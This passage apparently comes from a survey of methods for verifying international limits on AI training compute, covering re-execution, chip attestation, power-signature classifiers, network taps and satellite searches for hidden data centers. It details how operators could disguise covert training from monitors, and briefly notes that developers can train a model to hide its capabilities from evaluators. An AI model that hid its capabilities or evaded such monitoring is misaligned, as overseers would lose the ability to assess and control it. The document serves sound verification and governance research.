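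Operators can also make the answers independent of the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this. Engineers have to write and maintain new versions of the underlying code, and an early version slowed the models by about 20 percent. The answers become easier for a verifier to reproduce, but they no longer contain any trace of extra work in the batch. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require operators to use software that leaves such traces.

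### Evidence from the chip itself

Re-execution would be less important if chips could reliably record their own work. A chip could use the secret key that proves its identity to also sign a certificate stating that a certain model came from certain code and data. Baker and colleagues describe how this could work with Confidential Computing and secure boot, which ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software. The approved software could be designed to always issue certificates. Open-source software can already produce a limited version of these certificates.

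This would give verifiers the most direct view of what a chip did, since every other method has to infer it from outside. But the owner of the chip has it in its own building and can spend years attacking it. Baker and colleagues doubted in 2025 that the current or next generation of chips would withstand a state:

- Outsiders have repeatedly broken such features. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high security certification.
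- Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind.
- Chipmakers have a commercial reason to put speed and early release ahead of security.
- A rival state may not trust the company that designed or made the chip. China, for instance, would have to trust Nvidia.
- Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

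A flaw matters less if exploiting it leaves evidence. Shavit notes that most attacks on the hardware damage the chip in ways an inspector could see, so random inspections could back up the certificates. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likewise argues that hardware should be required to show tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, since no hardware can resist every attack. That goal is more realistic, but it requires the inspectors that on-chip checks were supposed to replace. Ansari also cites an estimate that strong on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

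### Checking without seeing the secrets

Xia et al. and Choi et al. assume that the verifier is allowed to inspect the model and the data. Rival states would be unlikely to agree to that. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager et al. (2025) treat this conflict between transparency and security as the central political problem for some agreements. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will also use AI and that an agreement may have to cover their systems.

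Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small group of chips with no outside connection that both sides have inspected. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the training record, and later brings the record into the cluster. There, a program that both sides have approved checks the record against the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and reports whether they matched. The verifier never sees the data, and the pass-or-fail result is too small to leak a model, since a checkpoint may take up terabytes.

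Baker and colleagues divide the work of guarding such a cluster between the verifier and the developer's side. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers to make sure the results are not falsified. The developer's side guards the room around the computers by searching people as they leave, blocking radio signals and limiting how much information gets out.

The two sides would still have to agree on the tests. A developer who knows the tests in advance may prepare the model to pass them, but if the tests are secret, the developer may worry that they extract more information than they should. One compromise is to keep the tests secret but limit them to querying the model, with no access to its weights, and to report only a short result.

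They would also have to agree on which chips to use. Exact re-execution is easiest on the developer's type of chip, but the verifier may suspect that those chips contain hidden functions. An American verifier checking a model trained on Huawei chips would face this problem. The verifier could have the developer convert the code to run on other chips, but the results would then match only approximately. Programs like Cankaya's could eventually work better, if someone extends them to training and to Chinese chips.

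Harack and colleagues propose something similar on a larger scale. States would install simple verification devices in their data centers and build a mutually verified data center to analyse the sensitive records. They don't think states could verify rules on data center computing today, but they expect it to be possible within a few years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". They are still hopeful about verification because they think states could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access. But physical access can't fully replace a trusted cluster for re-execution, because the secret code still has to run somewhere.

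The closest thing to a practical test is a pilot by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Baker and colleagues report that the institute used Confidential Computing to run confidential safety evaluations with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot is useful evidence that a government can test a company's model without either side revealing its secrets, but much weaker evidence about rival states, because all three parties wanted it to succeed.

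With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data in it or requiring others to trust any hardware. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies this to fine-tuning. The developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting model and the result, along with proofs that anyone can check.

Cryptographic proofs can be very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that would need about 23 days of preparation and another 18 days of proving for a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the work by having an auditor send requests like an ordinary customer and demand proofs for only some of the answers. The operator proves how close each of these answers is to what the declared model would give, because rounding makes an exact proof impractical. Ansari ranks cryptographic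 proof of training among the least mature tools for a treaty, so for large training runs a trusted cluster looks more realistic for now.

### When a true declaration describes a forbidden run

A training record can pass every test and still describe a run that the agreement forbids. Compliance with some rules is easy to check. The verifier can calculate the size of a run from its record. If the agreement bans training on instructions for cyberattacks, a program in the trusted cluster can search the data for them.

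A rule about what a model can do is harder to check, because someone has to test the model. Scher and Thiergart write that the verifier must know it is testing the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the tests must be good enough to detect the capabilities the rule covers. Hashes can largely solve the first problem, because they let the verifier compare the tested weights with those in the training record. A trusted cluster could help with the second.

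The third problem may remain even if engineers solve the others, because the science of model evaluation was still at an early stage when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024. A verifier who repeats random segments of a run can calculate the chance of having missed a violation, but an evaluator who finds no dangerous ability can't calculate the chance of having missed one. A different question might have revealed it, and developers can train a model to hide what it can do. Choi and colleagues point out that a verified training record would help. If the data include thousands of texts on breaking into computers, evaluators know to test for that ability first.

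A good test result also applies only to the weights the evaluators tested. If the developer later fine-tunes the model, its hash will change, and the evaluators may have to test it again. An agreement would need to specify how much further training a developer can do before a new evaluation is due.

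## Checking that declared clusters did nothing else

Repeating parts of a declared training run can confirm that it took place, but it can't rule out a second run on the same chips. Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip cluster declares 60 days of work in a 90-day period and says the chips were idle for the other 30. Inspectors need to know whether the chips were idle for those 30 days, and whether the declared work kept the whole cluster busy for the full 60.

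The basic method is compute accounting, which resembles the nuclear inspectors' ledger:

Unexplained computing = what the cluster could have done − declared work − verified idle time

If almost nothing remains, there was no room for a large secret run. The operator has to explain any large remainder.

### The margin of error

To estimate how much computing a cluster did, inspectors multiply the number of chips by their top speed, their utilisation and the time they were active. They can measure all of these fairly well except utilisation. According to Baker and colleagues, it can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent of a chip's top speed, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. When utilisation can't be measured, Avellar and Grunewald would let cloud companies assume a default value in their reports of each customer's computing. A default value is fine for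 routine reports but risky when the operator may be cheating.

At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A 5 percent error in that total is about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the 10^24 FLOP limit on training runs in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. The operator could hide a banned run within that error every quarter.

| Cluster | FLOP in 90 days | 5 percent error | Precision needed to notice 10^24 FLOP |
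|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 32 percent |
| 10,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.2 percent |
| 100,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.32 percent |

More frequent checks wouldn't solve this, because a cheater could spread the run over several periods and stay within the margin of error each time. A higher limit would help a lot. Two of the proposals compared earlier ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP, and an operator who hid 5 percent of a 10,000-chip cluster would need about 160 years to reach that limit. For a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, checking large clusters would require much finer measurement or some other kind of evidence.

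### Counting hours and counting operations

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chips. The simplest is to count chip-hours. Electricity meters show how long each server was active, and the verifier calculates how long the declared work should have taken if the operator ran it efficiently.

The earlier example run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 H100s 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. If the operator secretly reached 50 percent, the run would take only 80 days and leave the cluster free for 20 days, long enough for another 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The verifier could assume 50 percent to be safe, but then an honest operator who managed 40 percent would appear to have 20 days unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators improve their software, though this would mean giving technology to a rival.

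The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. But training software often repeats calculations because this is quicker than fetching the earlier results from memory. The repeats use power without counting towards the size of the declared run, so an operator could claim that power used for something else went into repeats. An agreement could cap the repeats, though this would make training less efficient.

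A bigger problem is that some operations need far more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. The most expensive operations took 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and the cheapest took 0.79, mainly because they used shorter numbers. Even among 16-bit operations, the cost ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. An operator can therefore do the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on hidden work:

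Most hidden operations = (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Under both constraints, a verifier who knows only the total energy and the declared number format can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, and the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast. This is a theoretical worst case, but in an actual attack, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity while using no more energy than an honest run could have.

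The worst case falls to 34 percent if the verifier re-runs the declared work and measures its energy use. The verifier would also have to know the clock speed of the operator's chips, and no method for checking that is ready to use. With further assumptions, including that the hidden work resembles ordinary language model calculations, the figure is 5.9 percent. If that held for 10,000 H100s, it would still allow 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden work in 90 days. The numbers may well differ for newer chips, but measuring total energy seems a poor way to enforce a low limit.

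### Recognising training from its power pattern

The remaining method is to check whether the chips' power use over time is consistent with the declared work. In a large training run, the chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference, such as answering customers' questions, has no such steady rhythm. A power sensor might therefore reveal that chips were training a model when their operator had declared inference.

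Classifiers can identify AI workloads well when nobody tries to disguise them. Ansari reports that earlier classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using data such as power consumption and network traffic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites 2022 work by Tang and colleagues as further evidence that AI can be distinguished from other computing when nobody is hiding it. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise, but several researchers have done so since.

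Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, with up to eight chips at a time, and their classifier told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and retraining the classifier to detect them. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier and could train only while that copy flagged nothing. Some of these tactics escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on other disguises from that round, the classifier detected 43 to 87 percent of the disguises it hadn't been trained on.

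The detection method did much better on disguised training across several chips, catching at least 99.6 percent of cases, which is encouraging because large runs need many chips. But the readings come from software on the operator's own machines, so a state that controls the machines could report false numbers unless the chips had new protections against this.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. From 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

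The researchers also tried four disguises, which slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent. They tested each disguise against a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, in which the operator trained a small add-on to the model and mixed this with a lot of inference. A rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. All the tests used a single chip, and the researchers devised the disguises themselves, so a state might find better ones.

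### Comparing the signal with the declaration

A verifier can use a declaration to detect undeclared work without knowing what every kind of cheating looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by an H200 GPU during declared inference and idle time, then trained a detector to flag anything else. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

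The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test was limited, because nearly all of those hours were idle time and less than half an hour was inference. Even this rate may be too high for a large site. With a separate sensor on each of 10,000 chips, it would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would probably have to ignore single alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run would cause.

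The recordings of honest work are also a weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the detector flagged almost all idle time as suspicious, a mistake inspectors would quickly notice. A dishonest operator could do more damage by training a model while inspectors made the recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one type of hidden training completely, without causing extra false alarms that could alert inspectors. Inspectors would have to control the recording sessions, spread them over several days, and regularly test the detector with training they arranged themselves.

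Kimpson used one small model on one chip. Scaling this up could require millions of sensors in tamper-evident housings, or far fewer if each covered a whole rack and states accepted larger errors. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and generators. Another unsolved problem, which Baker and colleagues raise, is that an operator might find a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual power pattern.

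A meter on the whole building would be much simpler to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this on simulated data. Their method tracks the rhythm of training even as it speeds up or slows down, and needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of honest cases.

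The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each training step widely. This hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but watching for a full day still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, training this way also took 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. Scher and Thiergart had expected that operators could smooth out sudden power swings at little cost, for instance by adding servers to a job gradually. A large enough battery could also flatten the signal, but the simulation didn't include one.

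The simulation provides less evidence about the small hidden runs that cause trouble for compute accounting. Its main training run normally used 90 percent of the AI workload's peak power, and the lowest share tested was 20 percent. A run of 10^24 FLOP spread over 90 days would need only about 3 percent of the 10,000-chip cluster. The simulated honest data center also had several small training runs in the background, so the researchers effectively set the alarm to ignore runs of that size.

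### Network taps

A network tap copies data as it passes between chips or servers. It could reveal much more than a power sensor, including the instructions the chips received and the data they worked on. Even the pattern of traffic can help distinguish training from answering questions. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips training a model together have to keep sharing updates, whereas chips answering separate batches of questions don't need to communicate with each other. New methods of training across distant sites may reduce this difference.

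The best place for a tap is on the connections that link individual AI chips to their memory and to each other, but these are also the hardest to reach. They carry terabytes per second and are often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Baker and colleagues say that tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data center. Connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to modify, but a tap there would miss whatever happens inside each server. It would also fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample.

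The verifier would then have to work out from the sample whether the cluster ran only the declared code. Nobody has solved this problem, and encrypted traffic would make it harder. Both sides would also have to inspect the taps closely, because a device that reads a rival's AI traffic could easily be used to spy. As a precaution, all parties could use the same simple, published design and take apart a random sample of the devices.

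*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at a data center's connection to the outside world. It would record a hash and a time for everything that entered or left, and the operator would later have to show that declared work accounted for the traffic. This needs far fewer devices, but a cluster could train for weeks on data that was already inside or that another model there had generated. Inspectors would also have to check that nobody carried the finished model out on a drive.

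The proposal is a schematic design, and no working prototype of a tap for checking AI declarations appears to be public as of December 2026. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people planned small demonstrations. They discussed building taps from programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or from reconfigurable chips, which are more secure. Power sensors are further along, since researchers have already tested them on real AI chips.

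### Non-AI work and government clusters

Data centers also use AI chips for weather forecasts, physics simulations and other non-AI work. A classifier may recognise this work as non-AI, but a cheater could declare a simulation to hide a training run. Kimpson's detector couldn't check such a declaration without a recording of the declared simulation. In the tests, its alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and it couldn't distinguish that work from training. The building-level method can also misclassify other work with a regular rhythm as training.

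Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work to other types of chip where possible. Otherwise, the verifier could re-run randomly chosen parts of it, much as with training. For a weather model, the operator could save the state of the simulated atmosphere at regular intervals, and the verifier could repeat the calculation from one saved state to another. If the work isn't sensitive, the operator could show it to the inspectors.

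Clusters that only a government uses are harder to check, because the work may be secret even when it breaks no rule. A state that simulates nuclear weapons on AI chips won't hand over the code. It may not even allow a sensitive power probe, because researchers have used physical signals to recover the design and weights of AI models (Gargiulo and Kulp). A slow meter on the whole building would reveal less but would also be worse at detecting small hidden runs.

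States could exempt a fixed number of government chips from monitoring and verify only how many there are. Under a strict agreement the number would have to be small, because 1,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Exempting 1,000 chips would matter much less if the limit were 10^27 FLOP.

### Switching chips off

The easiest claim to verify is probably that a cluster is disconnected from power. To complete 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a cheater needs about 320 H100s, which draw roughly 320 kilowatts with their supporting equipment. That draw would be obvious in a disconnected cluster, where the meter should read almost zero, but in a busy 10,000-chip cluster it is only 3 percent of a load that rises and falls all day.

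Chips that are off are also easier to check than idle chips. The A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle, depending on what it had just done. If 10,000 chips varied by that much, the uncertainty would be about 330 kilowatts, enough to hide the whole banned run from a meter that measured only total power.

Inspectors could disconnect the power cables, seal the racks and leave a meter and cameras behind. They would still have to count the chips from time to time, in case someone had moved them to another building. Nobody appears to have published a test of these measures at a real data center. The closest evidence is Kimpson's monitoring of a single idle chip, which produced one false alarm in more than eight hours.

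Shutting down a cluster takes little work to verify, but it is expensive for the owner, who would have $300 million of equipment sitting idle if the cluster held 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each. The owner could also easily break the seals and restart the chips long before other governments had agreed on a response. But a partial shutdown could make accounting easier. If the operator switched off 9,000 of the 10,000 chips, a 5 percent error on the rest would be only 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP per quarter, and hiding a run of 10^24 FLOP within that error would take about 19 months.

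## Finding undeclared facilities

Seals, meters and power sensors help only at sites that inspectors know about. A state could pass every check at its declared data centers and still train a forbidden model at one it left off the list. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that verification depends on the search for hidden sites, because without it inspectors monitor only the chips that states choose to show them. They also expect this search to fail sooner than the other checks as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

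Inspectors can confirm a declared site by going to the address and counting the chips, but no single visit can show that a country has no other sites. A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence if it was likely to find any hidden site. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a hidden data center. If a search would find such a site 80 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5 percent. If the search would find it only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 15 percent.

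Some search methods require the suspected state's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods partly by whether they need it. The table adapts that paper's list and adds points from Koopmanschap and Barten and from Baker and colleagues.

| Method | Does the host state have to agree? |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | No |
| Photographs from aircraft | Yes, if the aircraft enter its airspace |
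| Electricity records | Usually, unless spies obtain them |
| Permits and company documents | No, if they are public |
| Customs and supplier records | Not if another country holds them |
| Inspections of suspect sites | Yes |
| Reports from insiders | No, but protected channels need its cooperation |
| Interviews with staff | Yes |
| Espionage | No |

Researchers disagree about whether a state can monitor another's electricity use on its own. Wasil and colleagues say it can, because its spies could obtain grid data. Koopmanschap and Barten say the state needs the power company's help. For an agreement, it seems safer to assume that a hostile government won't hand over its electricity records unless the text requires it to.

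### Satellite images

AI data centers produce so much heat that most need large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. They also tend to have rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Warehouses and factories, which can look similar from above, rarely have all of these features. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts use such features to identify data centers and estimate their size.

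The analysts usually start with a lead. After learning from news reports that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land there and compared the new buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio by accident while studying a Meta data center next door.

This approach has worked better than one might expect. Epoch AI, a small organisation using mostly public sources, has located something like half of the world's AI compute. At its launch in November 2025, its database covered 13 large American data centers with about 15 percent of the world total, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 percent, according to *AI data centers*. In early December Epoch AI listed 96 sites and put the share at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of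 30 to 79 percent.

The other half isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, and it acknowledges that many data centers below 100 megawatts could be missing. But an outsider can't currently tell whether a missing site is secret or just hasn't been added yet. A declaration would make this easier, because analysts could rule out the declared sites and spend their time on the rest.

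The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more doubtful about finding unknown sites. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch's database, thinks that even very large data centers may look too ordinary to identify unless an analyst already knows where they are. Images work much better for checking claims about a known site, as a case study from the United Arab Emirates shows.

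In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman. A satellite image from the day before supports this. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and builders still seem to have been laying concrete in late May and June. The steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped, from opening the site by the third quarter of 2025 to completing the first phase in December 2026.

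The study's other case is xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where permits allowed 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs taken from an aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35, which the Federation of American Scientists calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

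The two cases are good evidence that images can expose a false statement about a declared site, but much weaker evidence that anyone could find a secret one, because both data centers were already well known.

Images can also provide a rough check of a site's declared capacity. Epoch counts the cooling units, estimates how much heat they can remove, and works out how much computing equipment they could cool. It expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would probably have a true figure between about 70 and 140. That is precise enough to catch a state that declared a 100-megawatt site as 30 megawatts, but not one that declared it as 80. Mistakes can be much larger. Epoch once applied the wrong cooling model to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that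 size.

Searching a whole country by satellite is expensive for anyone who doesn't own satellites. Commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million. Free images are detailed enough to show land clearing and new buildings, so a verifier could use them to decide where to buy more detailed ones. Cloud and smoke can temporarily block the view.

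Infrared images could reveal undeclared facilities by their heat. Wasil and colleagues consider such images particularly promising because the heat from large numbers of AI chips is difficult to mask. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can make thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful features of data centers to be visible at that resolution, but leaves testing this to future research.

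### How detection depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a site has to be before outsiders are likely to notice it. The table gives their results for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Prospects of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building this small | Mostly detectable |
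| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning, as on 43 percent of US commercial buildings | Nothing distinctive to look for |

The first row depends on a small building having a lot of cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

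The 10-megawatt figure comes from a test that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Clymer's classifier recognised every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are a very small sample, and none was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier could stop working anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites were in the test, or how often the classifier mistook another building for a data center. A large country has millions of buildings, so even a low rate of such mistakes would produce a long list of false leads in a search. They acknowledge that their estimate rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

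Some data centers above 10 megawatts can also be hard to identify by their cooling equipment. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Amazon isn't trying to hide these buildings, so a search based on cooling equipment could miss some large sites even when nobody is cheating. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

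The estimates become much less certain if a state is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Their only firmer limit is the rough ceiling of a million that they derive from chip production. *Additional research for Plan A*, by the team behind the scenario *AI 2040*, says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

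How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limits. At 40 percent utilisation, hidden clusters of different sizes would need the following times to complete a forbidden run:

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A search that reliably found every site with 10,000 H100s would be good enough for a limit of 10^27 FLOP, at least for now. It would be nearly useless for the 10^24 FLOP limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, because a cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in a month.

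A secret project may not need a large site. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to train one model across many distant clusters, perhaps at a somewhat higher cost. In one of their examples, 20 data centers, each with 5,000 H100s, work together as a cluster of 100,000. Each data center would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they consider that too little to stand out. They therefore recommend relying mainly on tracking chips from the factory onward and using searches for data centers as a supplement.

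The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, has since published a more confident assessment. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a distributed training operation secret. This may be right, since spreading training across more sites generally involves more builders, suppliers and operators who might talk. But MIRI also promotes the agreement that depends on this conclusion, and there appears to have been no public test of such a search against a team trying to avoid it.

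### Electricity, permits and suppliers

Most offices and shops use much less electricity at night, while a data center draws a fairly steady load around the clock. If power companies shared their records, a verifier could look for large, steady loads that didn't match any declared site.

Many other customers have similar loads, including smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals. In the United States, officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of about 75 megawatts each. A steady load of 10 megawatts is therefore a reason to check a satellite image of the address, but not proof of an AI data center. A threshold of 0.1 megawatts would produce millions of candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a determined state could defeat power monitoring fairly easily at any size. They still see value in combining it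 with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may use a suspicious amount of power.

Building permits can provide more detail. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel. The application may include the number and power of the generators, the address, the owner and the blueprints. Epoch compares such documents with its own estimates. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, its analysts calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from the fans visible in an image, and a permit listed almost exactly the same figure.

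Permits are less useful for finding a government's undeclared data centers than a company's. Local authorities decide what to publish, and practices vary widely even within the United States. A state building a secret data center would be very unlikely to publish the permit application. Public permits could still help a verifier identify the many legitimate data centers, which would leave fewer buildings to investigate.

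Foreign suppliers may be a better source, because the suspected state doesn't control their records. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialised components besides AI chips. If a manufacturer delivered cooling equipment for 50 megawatts to a region with no declared data center, the verifier could ask where it went. Wasil and colleagues similarly suggest comparing customs records with the needs of declared sites. As a model, they cite the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks buyers of American arms before and after shipment.

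Wasil and colleagues also propose that banks report unusually large purchases of AI hardware. American banks already file reports on suspicious transactions, and in the early 2010s one of these reports led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. Such records work best for goods that cross a border, and would reveal much less about a country that made its own chips and cooling equipment.

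### Inspecting suspect sites

Images and electricity records can make a building look suspicious, but someone has to go inside to find out whether it contains AI chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest short-notice inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, though no member of that treaty is known to have requested one. Inspectors can enter only if the host state lets them in, but an agreement could treat a refusal as a violation.

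Visiting every large data center would be impractical. The New START treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At that rate, visiting the roughly 500 data centers estimated to have had more than 10 megawatts in 2023 would take almost 28 years. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI, so most of these visits would have found few AI chips or none. An AI agreement could allow more inspections, but inspectors would still need good leads to choose which sites to visit.

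Some leads may point to an area rather than a building. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a nuclear explosion. A similar right could be useful if an informant knew only that a data center was near a certain town. Sensors that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions might then help narrow the search, but they have to be close to the site, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a whole country.

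Governments will worry that inspectors might see more than AI chips, because some large data centers run classified networks unrelated to AI. Inspectors would need to know only whether a building held more AI chips than the threshold allowed, so the agreement could let the host cover screens and documents and keep inspectors away from other equipment. Inspectors would still have to see enough of the building to be sure that the host had not left out a room.

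Any delay in letting inspectors in would be a problem, because AI chips that have been removed leave no trace comparable to uranium particles. But a power supply and cooling system for 10,000 chips would be hard to dismantle in a few days. If inspectors found these serving an empty hall, the host would need to explain why, though the discovery would not prove what had been there.

An undeclared cluster could also be inside a declared data center. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction to check that the building matches the plans and has no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers. Satellite images taken before the roof goes on may also help, because the foundations sometimes show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. Construction visits seem fairly easy to include in an agreement, since inspectors would already have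 the right to visit declared sites.

### Evidence from people

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the builders, technicians and suppliers who would know about a secret data center. Baker and colleagues see whistleblower programs, interviews and espionage as ways to learn from such people. None requires new technology, so they are among the few methods that could be ready on short notice.

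Insiders have exposed secret weapons programmes before. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs and details of the weapons work there. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in the Soviet germ-weapons programme, defected to Britain and revealed how large the programme was.

These cases are less encouraging than they look. Dimona had been running for more than 20 years when Vanunu spoke out, and the Soviet programme had been growing for about 15 years when Pasechnik defected. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu, who then spent 18 years in prison, which probably discouraged others. Successes are also easier to remember than failures. No insider revealed Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and much of Syria's chemical programme stayed hidden until Assad's government fell.

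### Channels and rewards

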